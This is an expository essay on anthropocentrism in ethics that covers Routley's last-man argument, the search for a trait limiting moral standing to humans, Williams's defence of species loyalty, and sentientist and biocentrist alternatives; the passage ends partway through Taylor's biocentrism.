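# Anthropocentrism in moral philosophy: the critique from environmental ethics and what it means for emerging technologies

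## What is anthropocentrism in ethics?

Anthropocentrism in ethics is the view that only human beings matter morally in their own right. People who hold it can still object to pollution, deforestation or cruelty to animals, but only because of how these affect present or future human beings. Western moral philosophers largely took the view for granted until the early 1970s, when some who worked on environmental questions began to attack it. Others have since defended it or milder versions of it. The debate began over wilderness and wildlife and now extends to engineered organisms and AI systems.

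Suppose a company digs an open-pit mine in a remote valley where nobody lives or plans to visit. The waste reaches no town's water, and the miners go home safe and well paid. The pit destroys the hillside and kills the shrubs and most of the lizards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) includes a similar example near its start, about whether a mining company has a moral obligation to restore previously unspoiled land that it has dug up. If only humans count, and no human has lost anything, then it is unclear for whose sake the company should restore the land, and it has wronged nobody. Many people find that hard to accept, though they may disagree about whether the victim is the lizards, the shrubs, or the valley itself.

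### Moral standing and value

A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. Some writers call this moral status or moral considerability. The course notes *The Question of Moral Standing or Intrinsic Value and the Anthropocentric Answer* contrast people, who have moral standing, with pieces of chalk, which do not. A visitor who snaps all the chalk in a classroom may wrong the school that bought it, but he cannot wrong the chalk. He has a direct duty to the school, while any duty he has concerning the chalk is indirect because he owes it to somebody else. Anthropocentrism makes every duty concerning animals and plants indirect in this way. Kant, for example, objected to cruelty to dogs on the ground that it hardens people towards one another.

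A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is only a moral patient, since anyone who hurts it wrongs it but nobody blames it for crying through the night.

Philosophers distinguish instrumental value from intrinsic value. A thing has instrumental value if it is a means to an end. Fruit has instrumental value for the bats that eat it because it helps them survive, and a wild plant has instrumental value for people if it yields a medicine or looks beautiful. A thing has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake. The plant has intrinsic value too if it would still be worth protecting after chemists had learned to make the medicine and nobody admired the plant anymore. Most philosophers accept that intrinsic value gives moral agents a duty to protect the thing, or at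 least not to damage it, unless something more important overrides that duty.

Writers in the field often treat intrinsic value and moral standing as the same thing. This usually does little harm, but the two are distinct. Someone might think that the valley is valuable for its own sake, and that the mine is wrong for that reason, without thinking that anyone can wrong a valley.

### The senses of the word

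Anthropocentrism in ethics is the view that only humans have moral standing. All ethics is human-centred in another sense, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* grants, because humans are, as far as anyone knows, the only beings who reason about it. *Environmental Ethics* gives the example of a camper who comes across a bear and shoots it dead on a whim. An anthropocentrist can say that the camper has shown a bad character, or has deprived other people of a beautiful sight, but not that he has wronged the bear. The camper is responsible because only he could have asked himself whether to shoot. But this doesn't show that only human deaths matter, just as the fact that only the judge passes sentence doesn't show that only the judge has something at stake in the trial.

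Mylius (2018), in *Three Types of Anthropocentrism*, distinguishes perceptual, descriptive and normative anthropocentrism. He applies the word to paradigms, by which he means the sets of assumptions and methods that people think with.

Perceptual anthropocentrism is unavoidable for humans, because all human knowledge comes through human senses. Those senses are limited; the ear, for instance, cannot detect sounds above about 20 kilohertz, which bats hear well. Instruments extend the range of the senses, but a human still has to read them.

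A paradigm is descriptively anthropocentric when it starts from human beings or orders everything else around them. Mylius compares it with heliocentrism in astronomy, which puts the sun at the centre of the solar system without implying that it is the most valuable object there. This is often harmless, as when a human anatomy textbook leaves out the pincers of crabs. It does more damage when scholars build a concept from human cases and then forget that they did so. A linguist who models language on human speech will conclude that no other animal has language. Mylius likens this to the British colonisers of Australia, who looked for currency, buildings and written texts like their own, found none, and concluded that the people living there had no civilisation.

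Mylius divides normative anthropocentrism into a passive and an active form. The passive form is the influence of a human-centred description on later inquiry. For example, a linguist who starts from such a description will ask how birds manage without language, and will probably never ask what birdsong and speech have in common. The active form consists of claims that humans are superior or that only they have value, together with the rules people draw from such claims. Mylius distinguishes "Only humans have values", which may simply describe, truly or falsely, who does the valuing, from "Only humans have value", which is a moral judgement and does not follow from the first statement.

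When environmental philosophers say "anthropocentrism" without a qualifier, they usually mean the strong form of the active normative view, that only humans have moral standing. A milder view, which Routley and Routley called the Greater Value Thesis in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), lets nonhumans count for something but always gives humans greater value or preference because of their species. The Routleys rejected this view too, arguing in a footnote that if a boat has room for one more and the choice is between Adolf Hitler and a wombat that has lived a decent and kindly life, the thesis requires the rescuer to take Hitler.

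The example is a reason to reject the word "always", but not the milder view that human lives normally weigh more and that a particular human can forfeit the advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view, anthropocentrism "in a weak sense", on which promoting human interests at the expense of other things is nearly always justified. (The philosopher Bryan Norton uses "weak anthropocentrism" for a different idea, that value rests on considered human preferences, which experience of nature can change.) How much the milder view differs from the strong one in practice depends on how much more humans count. If every human interest, however small, outweighs every nonhuman interest, however grave, then the lizards in the valley make a difference only where no human wants anything from the ground they live on. If a human merely takes priority over a lizard when both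 their lives are at risk, a modest profit may not justify the pit.

### Speciesism and human chauvinism

One way to deal with the word's many senses is to stop using it, as the political theorist Hayward (1997) recommends in *Anthropocentrism* for debates about environmental values. He first distinguishes the error of seeing humans as the centre or purpose of the world from the ethical error of giving human interests exclusive or arbitrarily preferential consideration. Neither error implies the other. Aristotle apparently thought that nature had made all things for the sake of man, and a person who agrees with him will readily treat a valley as a means to human ends. But someone who has learned from Darwin that evolution had no such purpose can still maintain that only humans count morally. Even if science has refuted Aristotle's picture of the world, critics of the moral view therefore need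 a separate argument.

Hayward also thinks much human-centredness is innocent. People cannot help thinking as humans, and he cites the philosopher Mary Midgley's remark that they are right to have a particular regard for their own kin and species. Even treating a being as a means can be innocent. To mend a patient's body, a doctor has to think of it as a mechanism, and she goes wrong only if she forgets that it belongs to a person.

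In Hayward's view, what is left to condemn is better called speciesism or human chauvinism. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Hayward reserves the term for cases where the reason is morally arbitrary. If suffering is a reason not to hurt a human, for example, it is arbitrary to disregard suffering in a pig. Human chauvinism is harder to define. The Routleys use the term for substantially inferior treatment of nonhumans without sufficient justification. Hayward narrows it to a disposition to choose the tests of moral worth so that humans always pass and everything else always fails. Someone might argue, for instance, that animals do not count because they cannot use symbols, and then, when an ape learns to use symbols, claim that what matters is grammar. A single revision like this may be honest, but repeated revisions in the same direction raise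 the suspicion that the conclusion came first. Hayward concedes that this suspicion is hard to prove conclusively, though signs of a bad conscience or of spurious argument may sometimes reveal the chauvinism.

The renaming is politically useful because a complaint about human-centredness sounds like a complaint that people care too much about people. That lets those who profit from a harmful practice dismiss their critics as misanthropes. Blaming humanity in general also hides the fact that particular groups profit from whaling or clearing a forest, and that clearing a forest harms the people who live there as well as the wildlife. Hayward argues that the fault is a lack of concern for nonhumans, which very often accompanies a lack of concern for other humans.

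The new terms also clarify what would correct the fault. If an angler defends his sport by saying that fish do not suffer, evidence that they do refutes his defence. Nobody could correct anthropocentrism as such in this way, because every test of what matters begins with human cases. People recognise suffering as bad in a fish because they know it as bad in themselves, and a value wholly unlike any human value could not guide anyone's conduct. Hayward argues that this element of anthropocentrism cannot be eliminated, but denies that it leads to chauvinism. A person who reasons consistently from human suffering may put an animal's vital interest above a human's trivial one, which a human chauvinist will never do.

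If that is right, Mylius goes too far in claiming that a descriptively anthropocentric paradigm cannot produce a nonanthropocentric ethic. The angler's case looks like a counterexample, since the reasoning starts from human experience and ends with a duty owed to fish. Mylius's own comparison with the sun also counts against this claim. If the centre of a description need not be the centre of value in astronomy, it is hard to see why it must be in ethics.

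Hayward's vocabulary has two drawbacks. His definition rules out legitimate speciesism, so whoever calls a view speciesist has already judged it, whereas anthropocentrism in the normative sense is a thesis that a person can state and defend. His terms also fit the lizards better than the valley, because rocks and rivers belong to no species. Hayward answers that nobody can identify a harm to an ecosystem without referring to the interests of some living species. He may be right, but that is a claim about what has moral standing, and a change of terminology cannot establish it.

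Zanghellini (2025), in *Affirming animal rights, anthropocentrically*, finds conceptual confusion in calls to abandon anthropocentrism. He takes normative anthropocentrism to be the idea that humans hold a special place in ethics, and he considers it unavoidable but still affirms animal rights. Under the strong definition, those positions would nearly contradict each other, so readers need to know which definition each writer is using before deciding whether two writers disagree.

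### How the challenge arose, 1967 to 1974

Public alarm about the environment came before environmental ethics. In 1962, Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* described the damage done by pesticides, and by the end of the decade many people believed they were living through an environmental crisis. White (1967), a historian, laid much of the blame on religion in *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis*. He argued that the main strands of Jewish and Christian thought set human beings apart from nature as creatures made in God's image, and presented everything else as made for their use. In his view, modern science developed within that tradition and carried on its arrogance. White looked for a remedy in minority Christian traditions, such as that of St Francis.

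White's essay had several strands, but most responses took up its charge against Christianity, according to *The Greening of Religion Hypothesis (Part One)* (2016). Historians have also complained that White dwells on beliefs and neglects economic and institutional causes. Attfield, in *Social History, Religion, and Technology*, has some sympathy with this complaint but thinks an adequate explanation needs beliefs and values too. Even a correct account of where anthropocentrism came from, and of the harm it did, would not show that the view is false.

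The question soon reached the courts. Walt Disney Enterprises wanted to build a resort for 14,000 visitors a day in the Mineral King Valley, then a remote game refuge in the United States. The Sierra Club, a conservation society, sued to preserve the valley for the valley's own sake. In 1972, the law professor Christopher Stone proposed giving trees and other natural objects at least the same legal standing as corporations, so that groups like the Club could speak for them. The Supreme Court narrowly ruled against the Club, which had refused to claim that the resort would injure the Club or its members. Three dissenting judges mentioned Stone's idea.

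In 1973 the Australian philosopher Richard Routley asked a world congress of philosophers in Bulgaria whether there was a need for a new, environmental ethic. He drew on the American forester Aldo Leopold, who had argued in *A Sand County Almanac*, published in 1949 after his death, that an action is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the community of living things. Leopold did not develop this idea into a systematic theory, and Routley argued that the main Western theories could not supply one because they amounted to prejudice in favour of a privileged class. He supported this argument with the case of a last man who destroys all other life, and concluded that the tradition needed a substantial overhaul.

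John Passmore, another Australian philosopher, doubted that anyone could carry one out. In *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974) he agreed with White that the Western attitude had been mostly despotic, but he also found in the tradition the idea of humans as stewards who look after creation or bring it to perfection. He thought that people do not drop an inherited morality because philosophers ask them to, and that a new attitude to nature would win wide acceptance only if it had some continuity with the old one. This doubt concerns what people can come to accept, so it would hold even if Routley were right about what they ought to accept.

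Joel Feinberg raised a different difficulty in the same year, in reply to Stone. He argued that only things with interests can have moral or legal standing, because a representative represents interests. A lawyer can say what a bear stands to lose, but it is less clear that she can do so for a shrub or a valley. Three positions emerged among those who wanted to go beyond anthropocentrism. Sentientism holds that all and only sentient beings, meaning those that can have experiences that feel good or bad, have moral standing. In the valley, that would include the lizards, if they can feel. Biocentrism extends moral standing to every living thing, including the shrubs, because each has a good of its own, meaning that things can go well or badly for it whether or not it feels anything. Ecocentrism extends moral standing to wholes such as species and ecosystems, and so to the valley itself.

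## Can moral standing be limited to human beings?

Sentientists, biocentrists and ecocentrists disagree about how far moral standing extends, but all deny that it is limited to human beings. Some critics of the limit describe a case in which a person seems to act wrongly even though no human loses anything. Others ask whether any trait that might set humans apart would justify the limit.

### The last man

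The best-known case is one Richard Routley presented at the congress in Bulgaria in 1973. One man has survived the collapse of the world system. He spends his remaining time killing every animal and plant he can reach, and we can suppose he does so painlessly. Nobody will be born after him, and he does not harm himself, but Routley thought he still acts wrongly.

Routley aimed the case at what he called the freedom principle, which he found in a 1972 book on economic growth and the environment. It lets people do as they wish provided that they do not harm others and are not likely to harm themselves irreparably. He considered it a core principle of Western ethics. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, reconstructs the reasoning as follows:

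1. If the freedom principle is correct, the last man may do what he does.
2. He may not do what he does.
3. Therefore, the freedom principle is not correct.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the principle must reject a premise. One could say that the "others" whom the man must not harm include deer and whales, and that even a painless death harms them. This keeps the freedom principle but no longer limits moral standing to human beings. In a 1980 paper, the Routleys also suggested a version in which the wilderness contains no animals, as a test for people who extend moral concern to animals but no further.

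Lamb notes how little the original argument establishes. Routley concluded from it that people needed a new ethic that dropped the freedom principle and offered "environmental grounds" for judging actions. He did not mention intrinsic value. His tentative repair was to forbid acts that would harm people if any were present, which makes the forest valuable to imaginary users, and he called this repair "none too adequate". The Routleys first said in 1980 that the last man does wrong because he destroys things of value.

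To refute anthropocentrism, a critic has to do more than refute the freedom principle. Someone could reject that principle because she believes that people have duties to themselves beyond avoiding injury, and still think that only humans matter. The argument against her has to be stronger:

1. The last man acts wrongly.
2. What he does is not bad for any human being.
3. If only humans matter for their own sake, an act is wrong only if it is bad for some human being.
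4. Therefore, humans are not the only things that matter for their own sake.

The philosopher Don Mannison, who described himself as a human chauvinist "for the time being", was not convinced that the last man acts wrongly. He asked what anyone could say to a person who does not share that judgment. A survey showing that most people condemn the last man would not prove them right. Routley could hardly claim that everyone condemns him, since he complained in the same paper that people feel no shame when they maltreat the land.

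The reaction can also fade. In 1903 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that no human being could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He judged that it was better for the beautiful one to exist. Lamb regards this as a striking forerunner of the last man, because both cases remove everyone to whom the surroundings could be useful. But Moore later changed his mind, and by 1942 he held that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having some experience. This makes it harder to accuse people who never shared the reaction of missing something obvious. Still, every moral argument rests on some judgement that its author cannot prove, so Mannison has given a reason not to rely on the last man case alone, rather than a reason to ignore it.

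Robert Elliot, an early commentator, doubted that traditional ethics would clear the last people on earth of wrongdoing. For some utilitarians, what matters is whether people's desires are fulfilled, even after those people have died. If Routley wanted in 1978 for stands of mountain ash to still be growing in 2078, anyone who fells them acts against a human desire. But this protects the trees only if someone happened to care about them. Routley had already objected to that in 1973, when he wrote that the survival of the blue whale should not depend on what humans "see on television". Lamb adds that the last man has desires too, and that the destruction satisfies them.

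The objection that has most force is that the fault lies in the man's character. Someone who devotes his last days to killing must be callous or spiteful, and people can condemn him for that without supposing that trees matter for their own sake. Routley tried to block this reply with a second example. This time the last people are numerous, and they know that radiation has made them infertile. They humanely exterminate the wild animals and the fish, farm all the arable land, and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. They do this for ordinary reasons. They may have reasonable needs to satisfy, or they may want to keep everybody employed so that nobody broods too much on the coming extinction. (The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott retold the story with the last people acting out of bitterness, and as Lamb points out, that spoils it.)

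The second example only partly succeeds. Good motives remove the spite, but they also make it less clear that anyone has done wrong, and many readers who condemn the last man will hesitate to condemn people who clear a forest to eat. A better answer is to ask why killing the animals and trees would be callous. If the last man spent his days kicking over heaps of gravel, we would think him bored or a little mad, but not callous, because gravel gives nobody a reason to leave it alone. Anyone who calls him callous towards the deer therefore seems to admit that the deer gives him a reason not to kill it.

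An anthropocentrist can avoid this admission by saying that destructive people are usually a danger to other people, and that we have learned to condemn destructiveness wherever we meet it. That may be true, but then our reaction to the last man is misplaced, because there is no one left for him to endanger, and she has to say that what he does is not wrong. Her position is consistent, but the surer one is that he acts wrongly, the less plausible it is.

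Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that trees have moral standing. In 1974 Routley's colleague Stanley Benn asked his audience to suppose that everyone was going to die next Christmas Day. He thought that anyone who cared about art would feel more regret if some of the greatest works were destroyed at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this feeling. And H. J. McCloskey had written in 1965 that even if the last person in the universe had a duty to preserve a great painting, it would not be a duty to the painting. The last man's duty may likewise concern the forest without being owed to it. It is easier to believe that he owes something to the deer, which would otherwise have gone on enjoying its life.

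Mannison also held that a world without anyone to value things has no value, so the last man's destruction would remove nothing of value from the world after his death. The Routleys replied that a valuer must exist somewhere but need not live in the world she values. A person today can judge that a planet rich in plants would be good even if nobody ever lived there. Lamb observes that someone who thinks all value comes from people's acts of valuing could accept this point, since the readers who judge the last man are real people.

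### Which trait would justify the limit?

In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and Routley argue against philosophers who thought that nobody could coherently deny that moral standing is limited to humans. Some of these philosophers appealed to definitions. One defined the value of a thing as its capacity to benefit someone, meaning a human being. The Routleys answer that a definition is beyond challenge only when it introduces an abbreviation. Words such as "moral" and "value" already have meanings, and ordinary usage does not confine them to humans. A science fiction writer can ask how people should treat sensitive and intelligent extraterrestrials without contradicting herself. Anyone who redefines the words to rule out her question has made a claim that needs a defence. The Routleys compare him to a club member who justifies the club's admissions policy by reading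 out its rules, and note that the same method could be used to keep the "Moral Club" for white men.

If the limit does not follow from the meaning of words, it has to rest on some fact about human beings. The Routleys set three conditions for a trait that could support it:

1. All properly functioning humans have it, including infants and people who are no good at logic.
2. No nonhuman has it.
3. It explains, without circularity, why humans may treat anything that lacks it as a mere means.

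The Routleys then list more than thirty candidates and mark which conditions each one fails. Consciousness meets the condition that all properly functioning humans have the trait, but other animals have it too, and the Routleys think that lacking it does not justify treating something as a mere means. The ability to use and learn language fails all three conditions. Infants cannot yet speak, and the Routleys think that some animals have the ability. A sceptic may reply that no animal has real language, but that does not address the case of infants or explain why language should decide who counts. The Routleys suggest that the ability to mix concrete would serve just as well, since concrete is a far more conspicuous feature of modern society than the use of reason.

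Such traits tend to fail because a demanding test excludes people who obviously matter, while an easier one includes animals. Many humans cannot reason if reasoning means proving theorems and drawing conclusions in words. If it means solving problems and fitting actions to goals, many animals can reason, some perhaps better than some humans. Philosophers usually call this the argument from marginal cases. It starts from the conviction that infants matter for their own sake, so comparing them with animals is not meant to demean them. It concludes that whatever makes infants matter cannot be an ability they lack.

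Moral responsibility comes closest to meeting the Routleys' conditions. In their table, it fails only the condition that all properly functioning humans have it, because babies and young children are not responsible for what they do. The Routleys thus concede that no nonhuman is morally responsible, and that responsibility would explain limiting moral standing to humans if every human had it. The second concession seems too generous, because the bear's lack of responsibility does not explain why the camper may shoot it, just as a toddler's lack of responsibility does not make it acceptable to hurt the toddler.

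A defender could answer that infants will become responsible later, but some humans have impairments so severe and permanent that they never will. The phrase "properly functioning" leaves these people out of the Routleys' first condition, though most defenders of the limit want to protect them too. The defender could also say that responsibility is normal for human beings and that this gives every member of the species moral standing. This covers all humans, but it bases an individual's standing on what others of its species can do, and the defender would still have to explain why the species is the group that counts.

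Other defenders treat morality as a contract among responsible agents who each look after their own interests. The Routleys reply that agents also make agreements for the sake of other people, or to protect a river, and that the theory has unacceptable results for humans. People who chose not to sign would have no protection. A baby would depend on someone signing on its behalf, and the Mafia could appeal to the same theory, since its members also agree to protect one another. The theorist can avoid these results by counting every human as a party to the contract, willing or not. But then the "contract" is little more than a convention of considering only humans, and it cannot justify that limit because it only restates it.

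The Routleys still give responsibility a role in morality. They picture moral obligations as a set of rings. Some obligations, such as those that come from promises, hold only among responsible agents. The obligation not to cause suffering covers every being that can suffer, and a narrower range of obligations can concern trees and rocks. Responsibility marks the edge of one ring, which may be why people mistake it for the edge of morality as a whole. On this view, a river can have moral standing without having all the rights of a person or being expected to keep promises, which answers the objection that such standing is absurd.

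A list of failed candidates cannot prove that no trait will succeed, and the Routleys say only that it is most unlikely. Their third condition is also hard to meet, since the trait must justify treating nonhumans as mere means. Someone who holds the Greater Value Thesis grants that animals count for something, so he does not need a trait that justifies this, but he must still explain why humans count for more.

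### Must values come down to human interests?

The philosophers whom the Routleys were answering had another way to argue that the limit is inevitable. The Routleys could not find it written out anywhere, but they thought that many people had something like this in mind:

A. Valuers' preferences determine what has value.

B. Valuers' interests determine their preferences.

C. Valuers are human beings.

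D. Therefore, human interests determine what has value.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the Routleys examine each premise. They doubt that valuers are human beings, because some valuers may not be human and some humans, such as newborns, do not value anything in the relevant sense. But they do not rely on this objection, since a defender could replace "human beings" with "persons" and keep the argument. They also revise the claim that preferences determine value. People can prefer what they know to be less valuable, as when someone watches a bad film instead of a good one, so the premise should refer to what valuers rank as valuable instead of what they prefer.

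They reject the premise that interests determine these preferences or rankings. They compare it with a familiar argument for egoism, that people always act on their own preferences and therefore always act selfishly. The mistake is to confuse who has a preference with who benefits from it. A woman who gives her coat to a stranger acts on her own preference, but the stranger benefits and she gets cold. The same can be true of a group. Members of an environmental movement may campaign against a mine that would make them and everyone they know richer, and not always out of concern for future people.

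An egoist will reply that the woman gave away her coat because it made her feel good. Similarly, a defender of the limit can say that someone who campaigns to save a wilderness he never expects to see has an interest in knowing that it exists. The Routleys answer that "interests" now includes anything that a person values. In that sense, interests do determine what people value, but the conclusion is only the platitude that values depend on what valuers value. If "interests" means advantage, the conclusion is worth arguing about but the premise is false, so the argument persuades only people who confuse the two meanings.

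Some philosophers feared that giving up the conclusion meant believing in values that exist independently of all valuers, which we could detect only by some mysterious sense. The Routleys reply that people can do the valuing and still value a forest for its own sake, just as a father values his daughter for her own sake.

The Routleys also demand an explanation from their opponents in return. If things have value only as means to human interests, what makes those interests valuable? If they are only a means to something else, the same question applies to that. The series has to end in something that people value for its own sake, and anyone who admits one such thing can no longer object that valuing something for its own sake is incoherent. The Routleys accuse John Passmore of this inconsistency. He held that things have value only for serving human interests, but explained the special worth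 of human beings by the civilisation they produce, as if civilisation were valuable in itself.

This refutes people who deny that intrinsic value makes sense, but not an anthropocentrist who says openly that only human beings have it. The Routleys think that such a person merely makes the view's arbitrariness obvious, because she will have to name a trait that sets humans apart, and they have already considered the candidates. Bernard Williams denied that she has to name one.

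### Loyalty to the species

In *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture, the English moral philosopher Williams starts from the claim that the universe has no point of view. Nothing is important or unimportant to it, so nobody can sensibly claim that human beings matter more to it than insects do. But human beings matter more to us, and Williams thinks this is all we need to mean when we give them priority. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without first asking how rational they are.

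Critics reply that "it's a human being" is no better as a reason than "he's white". Williams thinks the two work differently. Few racists ever treated race as a sufficient reason in itself. When forced to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or morals, which served to keep the system going. People who favor human beings usually make no such further claim. They could point to language or culture, but Williams doubts that these have much to do with why we eat some animals and not one another. He also rejects the claim that it is simply better for culture to flourish than for insects to do so, because he finds insects just as wonderful and because "simply better" brings back the point of view of the universe. Williams admits that, despite the difference from racism, preferring humans may still be a prejudice, and a very deep one.

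Williams then questions Peter Singer's alternative. Singer, best known for arguing that equal interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species, says killing a human is more serious because of properties such as self-awareness, which he would check for in each individual. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, presents Williams's response as a dilemma. If self-awareness counts because it matters to us, then being human should count too, since it also matters to us. If self-awareness counts because it is better in some absolute sense, Singer needs the cosmic ranking that he presumably rejects.

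Williams imagines aliens who are wiser and more virtuous than we are, and who conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us. He asks, "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research, *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). Williams suspects that people who care only about properties like self-awareness would have no principled reason to resist. He thinks that those who do resist draw on loyalty to their species, which resembles loyalty to a culture or an ethnic group. He knows that such loyalties have often come with lies and violence, but he does not think this discredits them all.

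Grau reports that Singer takes the other side, arguing that if a fair and well-informed judge could find no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should accept our own removal, because "my species, right or wrong" is no better than "my country, right or wrong". The reply is consistent, but most people will find it hard to accept, and Williams would have taken their reluctance as support for his view.

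Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, objects that species membership is arbitrary because it depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines a discovery that half of the people around us are made of silicon, and expects that we would not much care. Grau agrees, but argues that "human being" in Williams's sense is an everyday idea, older than any theory of species, and that we would keep applying it to our silicon neighbours. This answers the objection about chromosomes. But if "human" means those whom we recognise as one of us, then biology does not determine who belongs, and people have often excluded other people from that group.

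Savulescu also argues that when doctors let patients in a permanent vegetative state die, they show that we value persons, not human beings as such. Grau answers with an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond. We do not eat our dead, and a corpse has no self-awareness or interests that could explain why. The example supports Williams's claim that we respond to humanity as such, but not the claim that we are right to do so.

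A critic of Williams doesn't have to take the point of view of the universe either. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* points out that a person who denies that humans are more important makes that judgement as a human being, just as Williams makes his. Both are taking part in a human argument, and they have to settle which group loyalties are acceptable. Williams also objects to impartiality because he thinks that an observer who really took on all the suffering in the world would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that this observer has forgotten about happiness. Grau thinks that they miss the point, because no sane being could take on so much suffering, whatever pleasures came with it. Even if Grau is right, a person can weigh interests fairly without feeling them all, as a nurse does when she decides which patient to see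 first.

Jeff McMahan, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Williams, offers a more damaging reply in his reminiscence *Bernard Williams*. He grants that a special relationship can strengthen reasons to help. A mother has a stronger reason to rescue her own child than a stranger's, but the fact that a child isn't hers does not weaken her reason not to kill it. So if loyalty to the species is like other loyalties, it may justify saving a human before an animal with similar mental capacities, but it hardly weakens our reasons not to torment or kill the animal. McMahan adds that how much partiality a relationship permits depends on how significant it is, and he ranks shared species among the less significant relationships, along with shared race.

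The comparison with race is likely to offend anyone who finds Williams persuasive, and McMahan asserts it more than he argues for it. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, maintains that critics have misunderstood Williams's essay. But the distinction between helping and harming does not depend on the comparison. It applies even if the tie between human beings is strong, since a mother's tie to her child is stronger and does not permit her to harm other children.

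Williams meets the demand for a trait by showing that people can care about their own kind without first proving it superior. This also lets him include infants and the severely impaired more easily than those who rely on reason or responsibility can. But he does not show, or try to show, that only humans have moral standing. Grau reports that Williams thinks we already have reasons to extend our sympathies to other animals, and Grau himself defends Williams while finding the case for vegetarianism compelling. If a boat has room for one more, loyalty may be a good reason to take the human and leave the wombat, but it is not a reason to throw the wombat overboard when there is room for both. Loyalty is also no help in the case of the last man, since no other humans are left.

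## Where should moral standing stop: at feeling, at life, at ecosystems?

Suppose that two thousand feral goats, descended from animals that settlers left on a small island, are eating the last of a plant community that grows nowhere else. Fences have failed and nobody can catch the goats alive, so the plants will survive only if marksmen shoot the goats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the culling of feral animals among the problems that environmental ethics has to answer, and this case divides the critics of anthropocentrism. The goats can suffer, while the plants are alive but, as far as anyone knows, cannot suffer. The marksmen would be trying to save the plant community, which is not itself an organism.

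### Feeling

Peter Singer's case for sentientism starts from a principle that he calls equal consideration of interests:

1. An interest deserves the same weight as any similar interest, whatever the species of the being that has it.
2. Every being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
3. A being that cannot suffer or enjoy anything has no interests.
4. Therefore, all and only sentient beings have moral standing.

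The principle requires people to give a goat's pain as much weight as a similar pain in a child. It does not require equal treatment. Goats have no interest in going to school, so nobody wrongs them by keeping them out. The philosopher van der Deijl illustrates the boundary of moral standing by contrasting children and dogs with rocks, radios and robot vacuum cleaners.

On the island, Singer would count the pain of goats that the marksmen do not kill at once, the life that every shot goat loses, and the hunger of kids left without mothers. The plants would count for nothing. But birds may depend on the plants, and if the goats are going to strip the island bare and starve, a quick cull might reduce suffering. Singer's verdict therefore depends on the total gains and losses for all the people and animals affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a sum could also favour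 whaling or the ivory trade if enough people benefited. The American philosopher Tom Regan avoided this result by giving animals rights. In his view, any animal that is the "subject-of-a-life", with beliefs, desires, a memory and a sense of its own future, has a right to respectful treatment that no amount of benefit can override. Regan's theory would protect the goats even if killing them increased total happiness on the island.

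Neither philosopher gives the plants any moral standing, which conservationists find hard to accept. If a common grass replaced the native plants and fed the birds and pleased visitors just as well, a sentientist would apparently have to say the island had lost nothing. The best reply is that a plant community, like a great painting, may have intrinsic value without having moral standing. Singer cannot say this, because as a utilitarian he thinks only satisfied interests have intrinsic value, but other sentientists can. They then have to weigh the value of the plants against the lives of two thousand goats, and sentientism includes no method for doing so.

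The boundary may also be less sharp than the argument suggests. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, suspects that felt experience is conspicuous in three evolutionary lines and exists in fainter forms in others. If he is right, "all and only sentient beings" does not divide nature neatly, and a snail, for example, may count only to a small degree.

### Life

The American moral philosopher William Frankena wrote that if trees cannot feel, he saw no more reason to respect a leaf than a stone in his driveway. Kenneth Goodpaster replied in *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), reprinted in Attfield's *The Ethics of the Environment* (2008). Goodpaster agreed that sentience is enough for moral standing but found no good reason to think it necessary. A tree has a life to lose even if it feels nothing.

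Joel Feinberg made the clearest case on the other side, arguing that only things with interests can have moral standing. Goodpaster accepts this if "interests" means having a well-being that people can protect or damage. In that sense a tree has interests, since it needs sun and water, and a person could defend those needs if somebody proposed to pave the ground around it. Feinberg excluded trees by also requiring desires or aims, but Goodpaster thinks he never justified this stricter meaning. Feinberg also suggested that people assign plants their functions. That may be true of a hedge planted for privacy, but trees were growing and healing their wounds long before people planted them. In response to the worry that nobody can know what a plant needs, Goodpaster quotes Christopher Stone, who was surer that his lawn needed water than the Attorney General could be that the United States needed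 to appeal a judgment.

Goodpaster adds a weaker argument from biology. Sentience evolved because it helped organisms stay alive, he argues, so pleasure and pain look like aids to something more important. But what a capacity evolved to do does not determine its value. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped people leave descendants, yet hardly anyone concludes that love matters only as a means of producing them. Goodpaster concedes that the biology proves nothing, and his case rests on the claim that people can harm a tree.

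The American philosopher Donald Scherer supported the same conclusion with imaginary planets. Attfield reports that Scherer found nothing intrinsically wrong with destroying a planet called Lifeless, but thought most people would judge differently about Flora, where organisms live by photosynthesis, repair themselves and reproduce, but perceive nothing. Like the last man example, this one persuades only people who share the judgement, and someone might want to save Flora only because it is rare or beautiful.

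Taylor (1981) gives the most developed version of biocentrism in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*. He describes each organism as a "teleological centre of life", meaning that its parts and activities work together towards its own survival and growth. Crushing a tree's roots with a bulldozer is therefore bad for the tree, whether or not the tree can feel it. According to the course notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, this gives an organism a "point of view", though not a subjective one, which people can adopt by judging events as good or bad for it.

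Taylor does not claim that having a good of its own gives an organism moral standing automatically. He says that a person could grant that a tree has a good of its own, deny that it has any "inherent worth", and not contradict herself. To close the gap, he appeals to a way of seeing the world that he thinks an informed and reasonable person would accept. It consists of four beliefs:

1. Humans belong to the Earth's community of life on the same terms as other species.
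2. All species, including humans, depend on one another.
3. Every organism pursues its own good in its own way.
4. Humans are not inherently superior to other living things.

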